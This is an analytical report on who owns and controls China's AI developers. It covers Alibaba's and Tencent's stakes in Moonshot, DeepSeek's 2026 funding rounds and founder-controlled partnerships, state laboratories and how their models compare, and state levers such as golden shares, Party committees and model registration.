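Between them, Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Kling, and Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek. Both companies depend on the goodwill of Chinese regulators. Beijing might therefore be able to steer most of China's AI start-ups through these two companies, though these facts alone don't establish that it can.

Suppose officials wanted Moonshot to delay its next model and decided to act through Alibaba. Alibaba's managers would not ignore a serious request. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position.

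Alibaba might still do as little as it could, because a delay just before a listing would reduce the value of a stake worth billions of dollars. Its shareholders in New York could ask why it had damaged its own investment. If officials made a vague request, Alibaba would probably only make a polite telephone call to Yang, and they would have to be specific to get more.

Alibaba would then need enough power inside Moonshot to make it withhold a model. With 20 to 25% of the shares, it can't win an ordinary vote alone. Once Moonshot completes its move from the Caymans, Chinese law will require two-thirds of the votes for a merger, so Alibaba could block one together with another holder of about 10%, possibly Tencent. But managers decide whether to withhold a model, and the power to block a merger would not let Alibaba overrule them. Any special vetoes that Alibaba obtained in 2024 will have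 to end when Moonshot lists.

Prosus owns about as much of Tencent as Alibaba probably owns of Moonshot, and its stake shows how little power a shareholding of that size gives an investor when the managers disagree. Nobody thinks the Dutch government can direct Tencent through Prosus. The comparison is limited because the Dutch government has far less power over Prosus than Beijing has over Alibaba, and because Prosus doesn't rent computers to Tencent.

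Officials would have more influence over Moonshot through Alibaba's supply of computing than through its shareholder votes, as is also the case with the telecom operators. This would have worked well in 2024, when Moonshot was spending computing credit from Alibaba. Today officials would also have to approach Tencent, China Mobile and every other large cloud provider in China. They would then be controlling the supply of computing to a whole industry, which they could do whether or not Alibaba owned shares in Moonshot.

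Even then, Yang and his staff would have to cooperate. If Alibaba asked him to delay Kimi, Yang might also suspect that it was acting more to help its own model, Qwen, than on behalf of the government, so a message from a regulator would be more convincing.

Regulators do send instructions to start-ups. In April 2026 the planning body sent its instruction about American capital to Moonshot itself, and no account of that episode mentions Alibaba or Tencent as a go-between. There is also no well-documented case of officials using either company's stake in a start-up to change what the start-up built.

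Working through Alibaba makes more sense when Beijing wants a start-up to receive something. Officials could ask Alibaba to reserve chips for Moonshot, or to sell its stake to a state fund to increase public ownership of the company. Alibaba might agree to sell at a fair price, but at July's valuation its 23% stake would cost about 56 billion yuan, slightly more than the national AI fund is known to have left.

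## DeepSeek, from hedge-fund money to outside investors

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026. Moonshot, which is about as old, sold Alibaba a stake of about a third within a year of its founding. DeepSeek's main company was founded in July 2023 with registered capital of 1 million yuan, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026).

DeepSeek's early money came from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng that trades Chinese shares using computer models. Sacra says High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only source of funds before June 2026, while The Information credits Liang's personal wealth. These are probably the same money, since Liang made his fortune at High-Flyer. The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus Valuation* calls High-Flyer DeepSeek's owner, but the company register for November 2026 lists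 no shareholder of that name.

### What Liang could do without investors

For years DeepSeek followed the principles of "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization", according to NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). Its V3 and R1 models were famous by early 2025, yet its revenue that year was only about 48 million yuan, based on figures in The Information. Investors in a fixed-term fund would probably have pressed for more revenue.

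Liang could also give models away and sell access to them cheaply. In 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* put the new price at about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5's output. No city could demand local jobs in return for investment, and Liang faced no buy-back clause. But DeepSeek could spend only what Liang was able and willing to pay.

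### Why he took outside money

DeepSeek's first talks, in April 2026, were about raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By June the valuation had passed $50 billion. The Information attributes the change of plan to DeepSeek's alarm at Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic.

DeepSeek needed far more computing power to keep up. It was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, where it reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips, according to a headline on TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) reported that it also wanted money for model development and staff. ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of its researchers. DeepSeek had only about 300 employees in September, when it announced plans to hire 150 more, 金融界 reported. Outside investment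 also helps with recruitment because it puts a price on the shares a company can offer staff.

Liang was raising money mainly to buy computers, and existing losses were a minor reason. DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, and the June round alone would have covered losses at that rate for about 40 years.

### The June round

The June round raised about 51 billion yuan. 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) gives this breakdown, based on unnamed sources:

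| Investor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan |
| The battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund | 5 billion yuan |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 billion yuan each |
| Loyal Valley and Shixiang | 1.5 billion yuan each |
| National AI fund | 980 million yuan |

The terms also come from unnamed sources. The Information reported that outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights in DeepSeek and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms.

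The company register confirms part of this account. 东方财富网 reported that in July it showed two new shareholders, the national AI fund with about 0.28% and a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52%. If the fund paid 980 million yuan for its stake, the partnership's stake cost about 29.9 billion yuan at the same price. That closely matches the reported sums from Tencent, CATL and the other outside investors in the partnership, which add up to 30 billion yuan.

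Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to check. According to some reports, it went into the June partnership, but the outside investors' shares of that partnership already add up to almost 100%. The published entries don't show when or how his money reached DeepSeek, so the only evidence for the largest contribution to the round comes from unnamed sources.

### How the structure keeps control with Liang

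Tencent's June investment shows how the arrangement works.

1. Tencent pays 10 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengli and becomes one of its limited partners. It now owns a third of the partnership but no DeepSeek shares.
2. The partnership buys new DeepSeek shares. The register lists the partnership as the shareholder, so the partnership has the votes.
3. The general partner casts those votes. It is a small company called Hangzhou Chengce.
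4. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, so he decides how it votes.
5. The lock-up stops Tencent from selling for five years. It can't threaten to leave, or pass its stake to a rival whom Liang would not have accepted.

Liang would still control DeepSeek even if all these investors had bought ordinary shares. After both 2026 rounds, outside investors' stakes total 24.7% of the company, less than the one-third needed to block a merger.

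The partnerships protect Liang's control mainly against future share sales. If DeepSeek sold new shares on the same scale again, outsiders would own about 43%, enough to block major decisions if their shares carried votes. The arrangement also leaves investors without the leverage to ask for board seats and vetoes. June's investors did get preferential access to financial information and priority in later rounds, according to NextFin News.

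### The October round

DeepSeek raised the target for its second funding round from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion, then to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) links the larger target to rising chip prices and DeepSeek's wish to build up computing reserves and have cash in hand if the AI boom collapsed.

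DeepSeek reportedly ended up raising 105.5 billion yuan, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives a valuation of about 615.5 billion. The register implies a slightly lower valuation of about 605 billion, since Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57% of the new partnership, which owns 17.27% of DeepSeek.

中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释* (2026) lists the five shareholders that the register showed after the change of 17 November. Together they own all of DeepSeek.

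| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Almost certainly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the October partnership | 17.27% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the June partnership | 7.04% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund's manager |

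The published entries don't name the general partner of Ningbo Cheng'en. Liang's own shares and the two investor partnerships account for 49.9% of the votes, just short of a majority, so if someone other than Liang controlled Ningbo Cheng'en, the national AI fund's 0.39% could decide a vote.

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (2026) cites a calculation that Liang owns 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly. For that to be true, he must own about 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en, so he is very unlikely to have let someone else run it. Including its votes, he has 99.6% of the total, and the national AI fund has the rest.

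### Whether the October investors have votes

The voting terms appear to match those of June. According to the register, the October partnership has the same general partner, Hangzhou Chengce. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that the new investors have no votes either. The national AI fund again bought its shares directly.

Before the investors joined, Hangzhou Chengce had contributed 5,000 yuan of the October partnership's 6,000 yuan of capital, or 83.33%. Its stake is now 0.0001%, but it casts the votes for shares that others bought for more than 100 billion yuan.

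Nobody has reported whether the five-year lock-up also applies to October's investors. The partnership agreements are not public, and they may contain a right to remove the general partner in some circumstances.

科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the deal who said that investors' requests for better terms were almost always refused. DeepSeek told participants little about itself and rejected at least one investor that several fund managers had hoped to bring in.

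### How much state-linked investors own

The October investors' stakes in DeepSeek are smaller than their shares of the partnership. China Mobile holds 7.65% of the partnership, which owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, so its look-through stake is 1.32% (7.65% of 17.27%). The table applies the same calculation to the other state-linked investors in the register.

| Investor | Share of the October partnership | Look-through stake in DeepSeek |
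|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Citic Securities' investment arm | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| A fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| A fund linked to the chip maker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| National AI fund | None; it owns shares directly | 0.39% |
| Total | | About 5.0% |

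Press reports gave different figures for the national AI fund's stake. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* put the fund's June investment at around $150 million, or 0.3% of a company worth $50 billion. The more precise figure was 980 million yuan, or about $145 million, and the stake in the register was 0.28%. The October round would have diluted this to 0.23%, but the fund bought more shares for another 980 million yuan, at the price Tencent paid, and now has 0.39%.

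A strict count of state ownership would include only the national AI fund, China Mobile and China Telecom, which the central government clearly controls. Together they own 2.2% of DeepSeek. The 5% total adds financial firms and funds with looser ties to the state. Citic Securities, for example, has a state-owned group as its largest shareholder but many private shareholders too.

The Information uses the broader definition. It reported that state investors supplied 27% of the October money, compared with 2% in June. The 27% matches the combined share of the investors in the table.

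Some state money may also be hidden inside private funds. In September, 金融界 named state capital from the city of Hefei among the new investors, but none of the 31 outside partners has a name that identifies it as Hefei state capital. If Hefei invested, it must have done so through one of the funds. Private fund managers have a look-through stake of about 8% across the two partnerships, so the state-linked total would reach 13% if all the money they managed came from the state. The actual total must be lower, because Monolith's fund for the October round took money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the tea chain Mixue. A reasonable estimate of the state-linked stake is 2% to 5%, with perhaps a little more inside the funds.

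State-linked investors supplied about 19% of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026, own up to about 5% of the company and have 0.39% of the votes. Liang owns about 67% and has almost all the votes. The large increase in state money between June and October hardly changed the state's voting power.

### The national AI fund's direct stake

The fund is the only outside investor in DeepSeek with voting rights, and it can sell its shares whenever it likes. This special treatment could mean that Beijing wanted a foothold in the company. In October the fund bought more than three times as many shares as it needed to keep its percentage ownership unchanged, which suggests that it cares about the size of its stake.

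Even a very small direct stake carries some legal rights. DeepSeek is still a limited liability company, and any shareholder in such a company may ask to inspect its accounts. If one shareholder wants to sell to an outsider, the others may buy the shares first on the same terms, unless the charter provides otherwise. The fund might therefore learn early of a planned sale to a foreign buyer. Tencent owns about ten times as much of DeepSeek, but it holds its stake through the partnerships and so does not have these shareholder rights.

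The national AI fund's 0.39% stake could also be a token. In May, the Financial Times reported that the national chip fund, which finances the national AI fund, was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang was the largest investor instead. A government determined to have a say in DeepSeek could have insisted on leading the round. The stake it took is too small to block anything that Liang's votes support.

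The national AI fund's own rules may also explain its exemption from the partnership. 科创板日报 reported that one state investor stayed out of the October round because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. If the national AI fund has a similar rule, it could invest only by buying shares directly, and those shares came with votes. China Mobile and China Telecom evidently have no such rule, or found a way around it.

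The evidence suggests that the fund's stake is more a token than a means of control. The stake gives the fund a source of information, but nothing in the register or the press reports suggests that the fund can change what DeepSeek builds. According to Jiang, Liang told investors before the June round that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

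If the government wanted DeepSeek's shareholders to approve a transfer of the company, it would have to persuade Liang. Neither the fund's votes nor the money from China Mobile and Citic Securities would help much.

### Plans for a Shanghai listing

DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report in September. At that time, Citic was examining the company's business and finances but had not yet signed a tutoring agreement with it. In November, 郑 cited another unnamed source who confirmed Citic's role. Citic's investment arm also owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek through the October partnership, so if the listing succeeds, the Citic group gains from both its work on the listing and its stake.

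DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, the former venture investor Yan Wentao, in late September. Yicai reports market talk that the company will file its prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, mentions a listing in early 2027, with a restructuring beforehand. DeepSeek is still losing money, so, like Zhipu, it would probably need the STAR Market's route for unprofitable companies.

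DeepSeek must become a joint-stock company before it can list, which would weaken the national AI fund's position. A shareholder in a joint-stock company generally needs a 3% stake to ask for the accounting books, and has no automatic right to buy first when another shareholder sells. The fund would keep its votes, but they would be an even smaller share of the total once DeepSeek issued new shares to the public.

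The prospectus would also have to show who controls Ningbo Cheng'en and explain the voting arrangements, which only unnamed sources have described so far. If June's investors agreed to a five-year lock-up and DeepSeek does not shorten it, they cannot sell until 2031, several years after other shareholders can trade.

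## Laboratories that the state owns outright

China's state research institutes and the model teams of China Telecom and China Mobile have no founder like Liang who could turn Beijing down.

| Laboratory | Founder | Legal form | Who chooses the head | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City of Shanghai, 2020 | "New-type research institution" | Probably the city | Intern-S2, Atria Dawn |
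| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing's science commission and Haidian District, 2018 | Private non-profit | Its council | Emu (images and video), RoboBrain (robots) |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong province and Shenzhen, 2018 | "New-type research institution" | Probably the province or city | Peng Cheng Mind (2023) |
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | Zhejiang province with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, 2017 | Public institution | The province | A science model called 021 |
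| Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Central government, from 1949 | Public institutions | The academy, whose president the State Council appoints | ScienceOne Omni 2.0 |
| China Telecom's AI company | China Telecom | Subsidiary of a state-owned enterprise | China Telecom | TeleChat3, Xing4.0 |
| China Mobile's Jiutian team | China Mobile | Part of a state-owned enterprise | China Mobile | Jiutian |

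"New-type research institution" is a policy label, and a laboratory that has it may be registered as a public institution, a non-profit or a company.

Reliable budget figures are scarce. *BAAI* and *PCL*, two pages on the anonymous website LabIndex, put BAAI's annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan and Peng Cheng's at 10 to 12 billion, without giving a source. The Peng Cheng figure would be more than three times what Zhipu spent on research in 2025, so it needs better evidence.

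### What each legal form lets the state transfer

A public institution (事业单位) is a body that the state sets up with its own assets to provide a service such as research or teaching. The authorities above it can move its computers to another state body, but giving them to an outside organisation needs official approval. Models and code are easier to transfer, because since 2015 state research institutes have been allowed to decide for themselves whether to sell or license their research results.

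BAAI, by contrast, described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution" when it protested against its March 2025 addition to the US Entity List, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Chinese regulations reserve this legal form for organisations founded with non-state assets. Yet the Beijing government records that two government bodies launched BAAI, and DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* describes official support that included money and government data. BAAI's founding members include leading AI companies and universities.

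Nobody owns shares in BAAI. If it closed, the Civil Code would require its remaining assets to go to a similar public purpose, not back to its founders. The city therefore can't simply take back BAAI's computers and give them to a pooled international project. It would have to persuade BAAI's council, which would find it hard to refuse because the city pays many of BAAI's bills.

China Telecom's AI company took its first outside capital in January 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's admiring article *The first central enterprise AI unicorn emerges!* (2026). The four investors were all state-linked: the national AI fund, Beijing's AI fund, a fund under the train maker CRRC, and a media fund linked to the state broadcaster, CCTV. State bodies can transfer companies to one another without payment, but transferring this one would involve several of them, and China Telecom's listed company has private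 shareholders who could object to giving assets away.

Staff are the hardest part to transfer under any of these forms, because employees can normally resign with 30 days' notice. Some researchers also have other employers. *Atria Dawn*, a paper describing a model that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in September 2026, lists two contact addresses, both at Fudan University.

### How far behind the models are

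In November 2026, companies outside the state sector made all of the top 12 large open-weight models in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 341 points on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which combines many tests. DeepSeek's best model had 324, Alibaba's had 320, and the twelfth-placed model had 318.

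Artificial Analysis also publishes a more demanding Intelligence Index. The index's comparison of open-weight models includes developers from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, with scores as low as 14, but no Chinese state institute. The company may not have tested the institutes' models, so their absence doesn't prove the models would score badly.

The best direct comparisons come from the institutes themselves. The Shanghai laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model, on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory's paper, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), compares it with Kimi K2.5, a model of similar size released at about the same time.

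| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Competition mathematics (IMO-Answer-Bench) | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 74.3 | 85.0 |
| Customer-service tasks with tools (τ²-Bench) | 80.9 | 76.8 |
| Scientific reasoning (SciReasoner) | 55.5 | 15.3 |
| Biological sequences (Biology-Instruction) | 52.5 | 10.7 |

The state model was clearly behind in programming, slightly behind in mathematics and far ahead in specialised science. Moonshot has since released several stronger models.

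*Atria Dawn* (2026) makes the Shanghai laboratory look closer to the leaders. It reports that the new model beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on 10 of the 14 tests for which both had scores, and Kimi K3 on 11 of 15. Against Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, the model won six, lost six and tied one. The model did worse on tasks closer to paid work. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 59.6, against 61.6 for Kimi K3 and 65.1 for Qwen.

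### Models built on private ones

Atria Dawn is a further-trained version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The software developer Willison (2026) reported Artificial Analysis scores from August that put GLM-5.2 level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the base model already matched DeepSeek's before the state laboratory trained it further. The laboratory's published comparison omits GLM-5.2, so it is hard to measure how much the laboratory's training added.

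Several other state-backed laboratories also start from private companies' models.

| Model | Laboratory | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| Atria Dawn | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35-billion-parameter version | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Sage-Interaction | Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM team | ModelBest's MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
| Zidong Taichu 5.0 | A project that began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B |
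| Nex-N2.5 Max | A group started by the Shanghai Innovation Institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro |

China Science Daily's *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026) gives the origins of Atria Dawn, Taichu and Nex. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* and 杨's *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction* (2026) give the origins of the other two. Even the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro is an enlarged version of Intern-S1, which started from Alibaba's Qwen3.

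Starting from another developer's model is a sensible use of public money, since the base is free and training a new one is very expensive. But the state laboratories' best general models therefore depend on private companies continuing to publish theirs. If Zhipu and Alibaba stopped, the Shanghai laboratory would have to train its own base model or work from an ageing one.

China Telecom has gone further towards independence. It trained its TeleChat3 models entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, using Huawei's software, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. The models still trailed the leading American ones, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*. China Telecom's newer Xing4.0 is small, with 4 billion parameters active at a time, compared with 104 billion for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

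### Why the private laboratories are ahead

The state has plenty of computing power, but many users share it. The national supercomputing network offers more than 200,000 graphics chips to universities, institutes and small companies, according to the Henan government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia for its own use.

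The network's machines are growing quickly. CCTV's *AI“大脑”上新！国产人工智能开启实用“能办事”时代* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards connected to the network and serving more than 20 fields, from robotics to drug development. Over 70 applications have run on 10,000 cards or more. A large training run may need most of the cluster for weeks, and every other user would have to wait.

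Peng Cheng had an early lead in computing. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) called the machine Peng Cheng built with Huawei the world's largest AI computing platform. Its planned speed was 1,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That is roughly the theoretical speed of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by 2026 standards. LabIndex reports that a successor 16 times as fast is under construction.

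The government also gives these laboratories other work. Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, said in July 2026 that 70% of the country's computing resources were now in a unified database that the National Data Administration uses, according to Webull (2026). The database helps the country use its chips well but doesn't improve language models.

SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told central state-owned enterprises in February to provide computing infrastructure and bring AI into other industries, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). SASAC also wants breakthroughs in large models, but this is one of many tasks. China Telecom's AI company accordingly works on fraud warnings, flood prevention and customer service, where its speech model handles over a million calls a day. By contrast, a start-up like Moonshot can assign almost all its staff to its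 next model.

Pay is probably the biggest disadvantage of state laboratories. The state limits the total wage bill of its enterprises and many public institutions, and an institute without shares can't give its researchers equity. Zhipu's staff partnership held a stake before the listing that would have been worth about HK$28 billion at September's price, if it had kept all its shares. A state laboratory can offer a professor interesting problems and a secure job, but it can't match that kind of money.

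### Where the state laboratories are strong

The Shanghai laboratory's lead in science comes partly from about 270 billion tokens of training data, which it produced by writing detailed descriptions of figures, formulas and tables from scientific papers. It also built a separate component for long series of measurements, such as heart signals and animal calls, which most language models handle badly as text.

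Some of Intern-S1-Pro's very large margins over Kimi are less impressive than they look, because it had trained on the data collection behind the biology test, while general models probably had little practice with such questions. A specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data is a fairer comparison. It averaged 39.2 across 21 tasks, against 52.5 for Intern-S1-Pro, so the larger general model did improve results.

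*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a way to add expert knowledge to a model without retraining it. A small "memory" model learns one field, then it and the main model each predict the next word, and a third component sets the weight of each prediction. If the main model gives the right word a 20% chance and the memory model gives it 80%, equal weights produce 50%. A memory model for biology raised the main model's average on the Biology-Instructions test from 56.9 to 60.3. Other laboratories could use this method to add scientific knowledge to a stronger general model.

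In July 2026 the Shanghai laboratory launched a platform that connects its science models to analysis software, experimental data and automated laboratory equipment, Xinhua reported. The Chinese Academy of Sciences released its own upgraded science model the same day, according to the academy's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026). Several of the academy's institutes built the model, and together they have experimental data that no start-up could collect.

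The institutes also do work that benefits the whole field but earns little. The Shanghai laboratory maintains OpenCompass, a widely used set of tools for testing models, and BAAI runs a testing platform called FlagEval. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI.

Its paper on Atria Dawn examines how much of AI research people still direct. The laboratory analysed 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model. The participants judged that about a third of the tasks they completed with AI would have been infeasible without it. AI agents often proposed the methods, but people made most of the final decisions. These are the participants' own estimates, so they may overstate how much the AI helped.

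### The people who left for start-ups

BAAI was once ahead of the start-ups. Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* that its Wudao project produced China's first large language model and that several of the researchers behind it went on to lead AI companies. Tang Jie, who led Wudao, co-founded Zhipu. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Liu Zhiyuan, a co-founder of ModelBest, also worked on the project.

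BAAI brought together professors, students and computing power before private investors were willing to pay for large models in China. Once venture capital arrived, the same people could raise far more money outside BAAI, keep a stake in their own companies and choose their own products, while BAAI owned no share of what they built.

The state still benefits when researchers leave its institutes for start-ups. Atria Dawn is built on a model from Tang's company, and Sage-Interaction on one from Liu's. But judging an institute by its past results is risky, because the researchers responsible may now work for a start-up.

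### Foreign partners and foreign restrictions

The institutes already have more international scientific ties than most of the companies. In March 2024, BAAI helped host a meeting in Beijing at which leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits on dangerous AI. When the United States added BAAI to its Entity List a year later, BAAI pointed to its part in such safety dialogues, according to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025).

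The Chinese Academy of Sciences has experience of deeper cooperation through its Institute of High Energy Physics, which operates a particle detector called the Beijing Spectrometer. Physicists from more than a dozen countries analyse the detector's data together. Li (2026) reported in *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape* that researchers at the institute are now using AI agents to shorten that analysis. The particle measurements that the partners share are much less sensitive than an advanced AI model.

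Because BAAI is on the Entity List, suppliers generally need an American licence to send it goods or software covered by US export rules. Taiwan also has BAAI on its export-control list, according to OpenSanctions' *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. A pooled project that included BAAI and used American chips would need Washington's permission, even if Beijing and BAAI's council had approved it.

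## State control that does not depend on shares

Many scholars think ownership is a poor guide to who controls a company in China. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that large Chinese companies behave much alike whether the state or private people own them. All of them depend on officials for licences, loans and protection from competitors, and they carry out government policy in return. Of the 100 largest private companies, 95 had a founder or controller who was or had been a member of a political body such as the national legislature.

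That figure is ambiguous, because an owner can use a seat in the legislature to lobby officials, and Milhaupt and Zheng themselves thought influence ran in both directions. The best objection to their thesis is that ownership still determines who can replace a company's head. In 2004 the Communist Party rotated the heads of the state telecom operators among supposedly competing companies, whereas no official has the legal power to send DeepSeek's founder to run Moonshot.

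In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that economic policy under Xi Jinping has come to put the Party's own security ahead of growth. They point to Party organisations inside companies, state investment in private firms and demands that businesses show political loyalty.

Their account may credit officials with more common purpose than they have. Private owners often seek out local governments as partners because they can help with land and permits, so a state stake may mean that a founder is using the state. The cities that invested in Zhipu were competing for its offices, which does not look like a plan to strengthen the Party.

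Both works are about Chinese business in general. Officials' power over an AI developer depends on the particular instruments they can use.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state stake, usually 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat. The internet regulator (CAC) issued rules in 2017 that provide for such shares in companies that supply online news, so the shares' legal basis is media regulation.

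In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including the China Internet Investment Fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, although an ordinary shareholder with 1% could not elect any. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a CAC official. In 2023 state investors took similar 1% stakes in Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary, and Tencent Culture Media.

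A golden-share director with one of three board seats can learn about plans early and object to them, but the other two directors can outvote him. The stake is in a subsidiary, not in the Cayman parent where ByteDance's global investors hold their shares. The three subsidiaries work in news, video and other media. There is no public case of a golden-share director changing what a model team built. Officials who dislike a product can threaten the subsidiary's licences, which would worry managers more than losing a board vote.

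### Party committees

China's Company Law requires companies to let Party organisations operate inside them, and the Party's charter calls for one wherever at least three Party members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal role is weaker. It is supposed to see that the company obeys the law and follows Party policy, but it doesn't appoint the managers.

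By the Chinese Communist Party's count, 73% of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. The count includes both branches of three colleagues who meet after work and the large committees at internet companies.

In April 2018 the media regulator ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public, promised to strengthen Party work inside the company, and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The secretary of ByteDance's Party committee was also its editor-in-chief, so he was well placed to carry out these promises, but the pressure had come from the regulator. A Party secretary is usually a paid company executive, and one who opposed the founder without a regulator's support would be in a weak position.

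### Registering models with the internet regulator

Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control is a central aim of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Under the generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess the chatbot's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The technical standard issued in 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

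Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, during a race to answer ChatGPT. It could not open the chatbot to everyone until 31 August, more than five months later, when the regulator had cleared a first group of services.

Registration applies only to services offered to the public in China, and research and internal company use are exempt. A laboratory can therefore train a model and sell it abroad without registering it. If the CAC cancelled Kimi's registration, Moonshot would lose its Chinese chatbot users, but it has earned more overseas than in China since February 2026.

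The CAC can also investigate how a developer handles data. In September 2026 it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, is a start-up founded in 2022 that had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It released Manus in March 2025, and two months later the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, a move that also allowed it to avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms,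 according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

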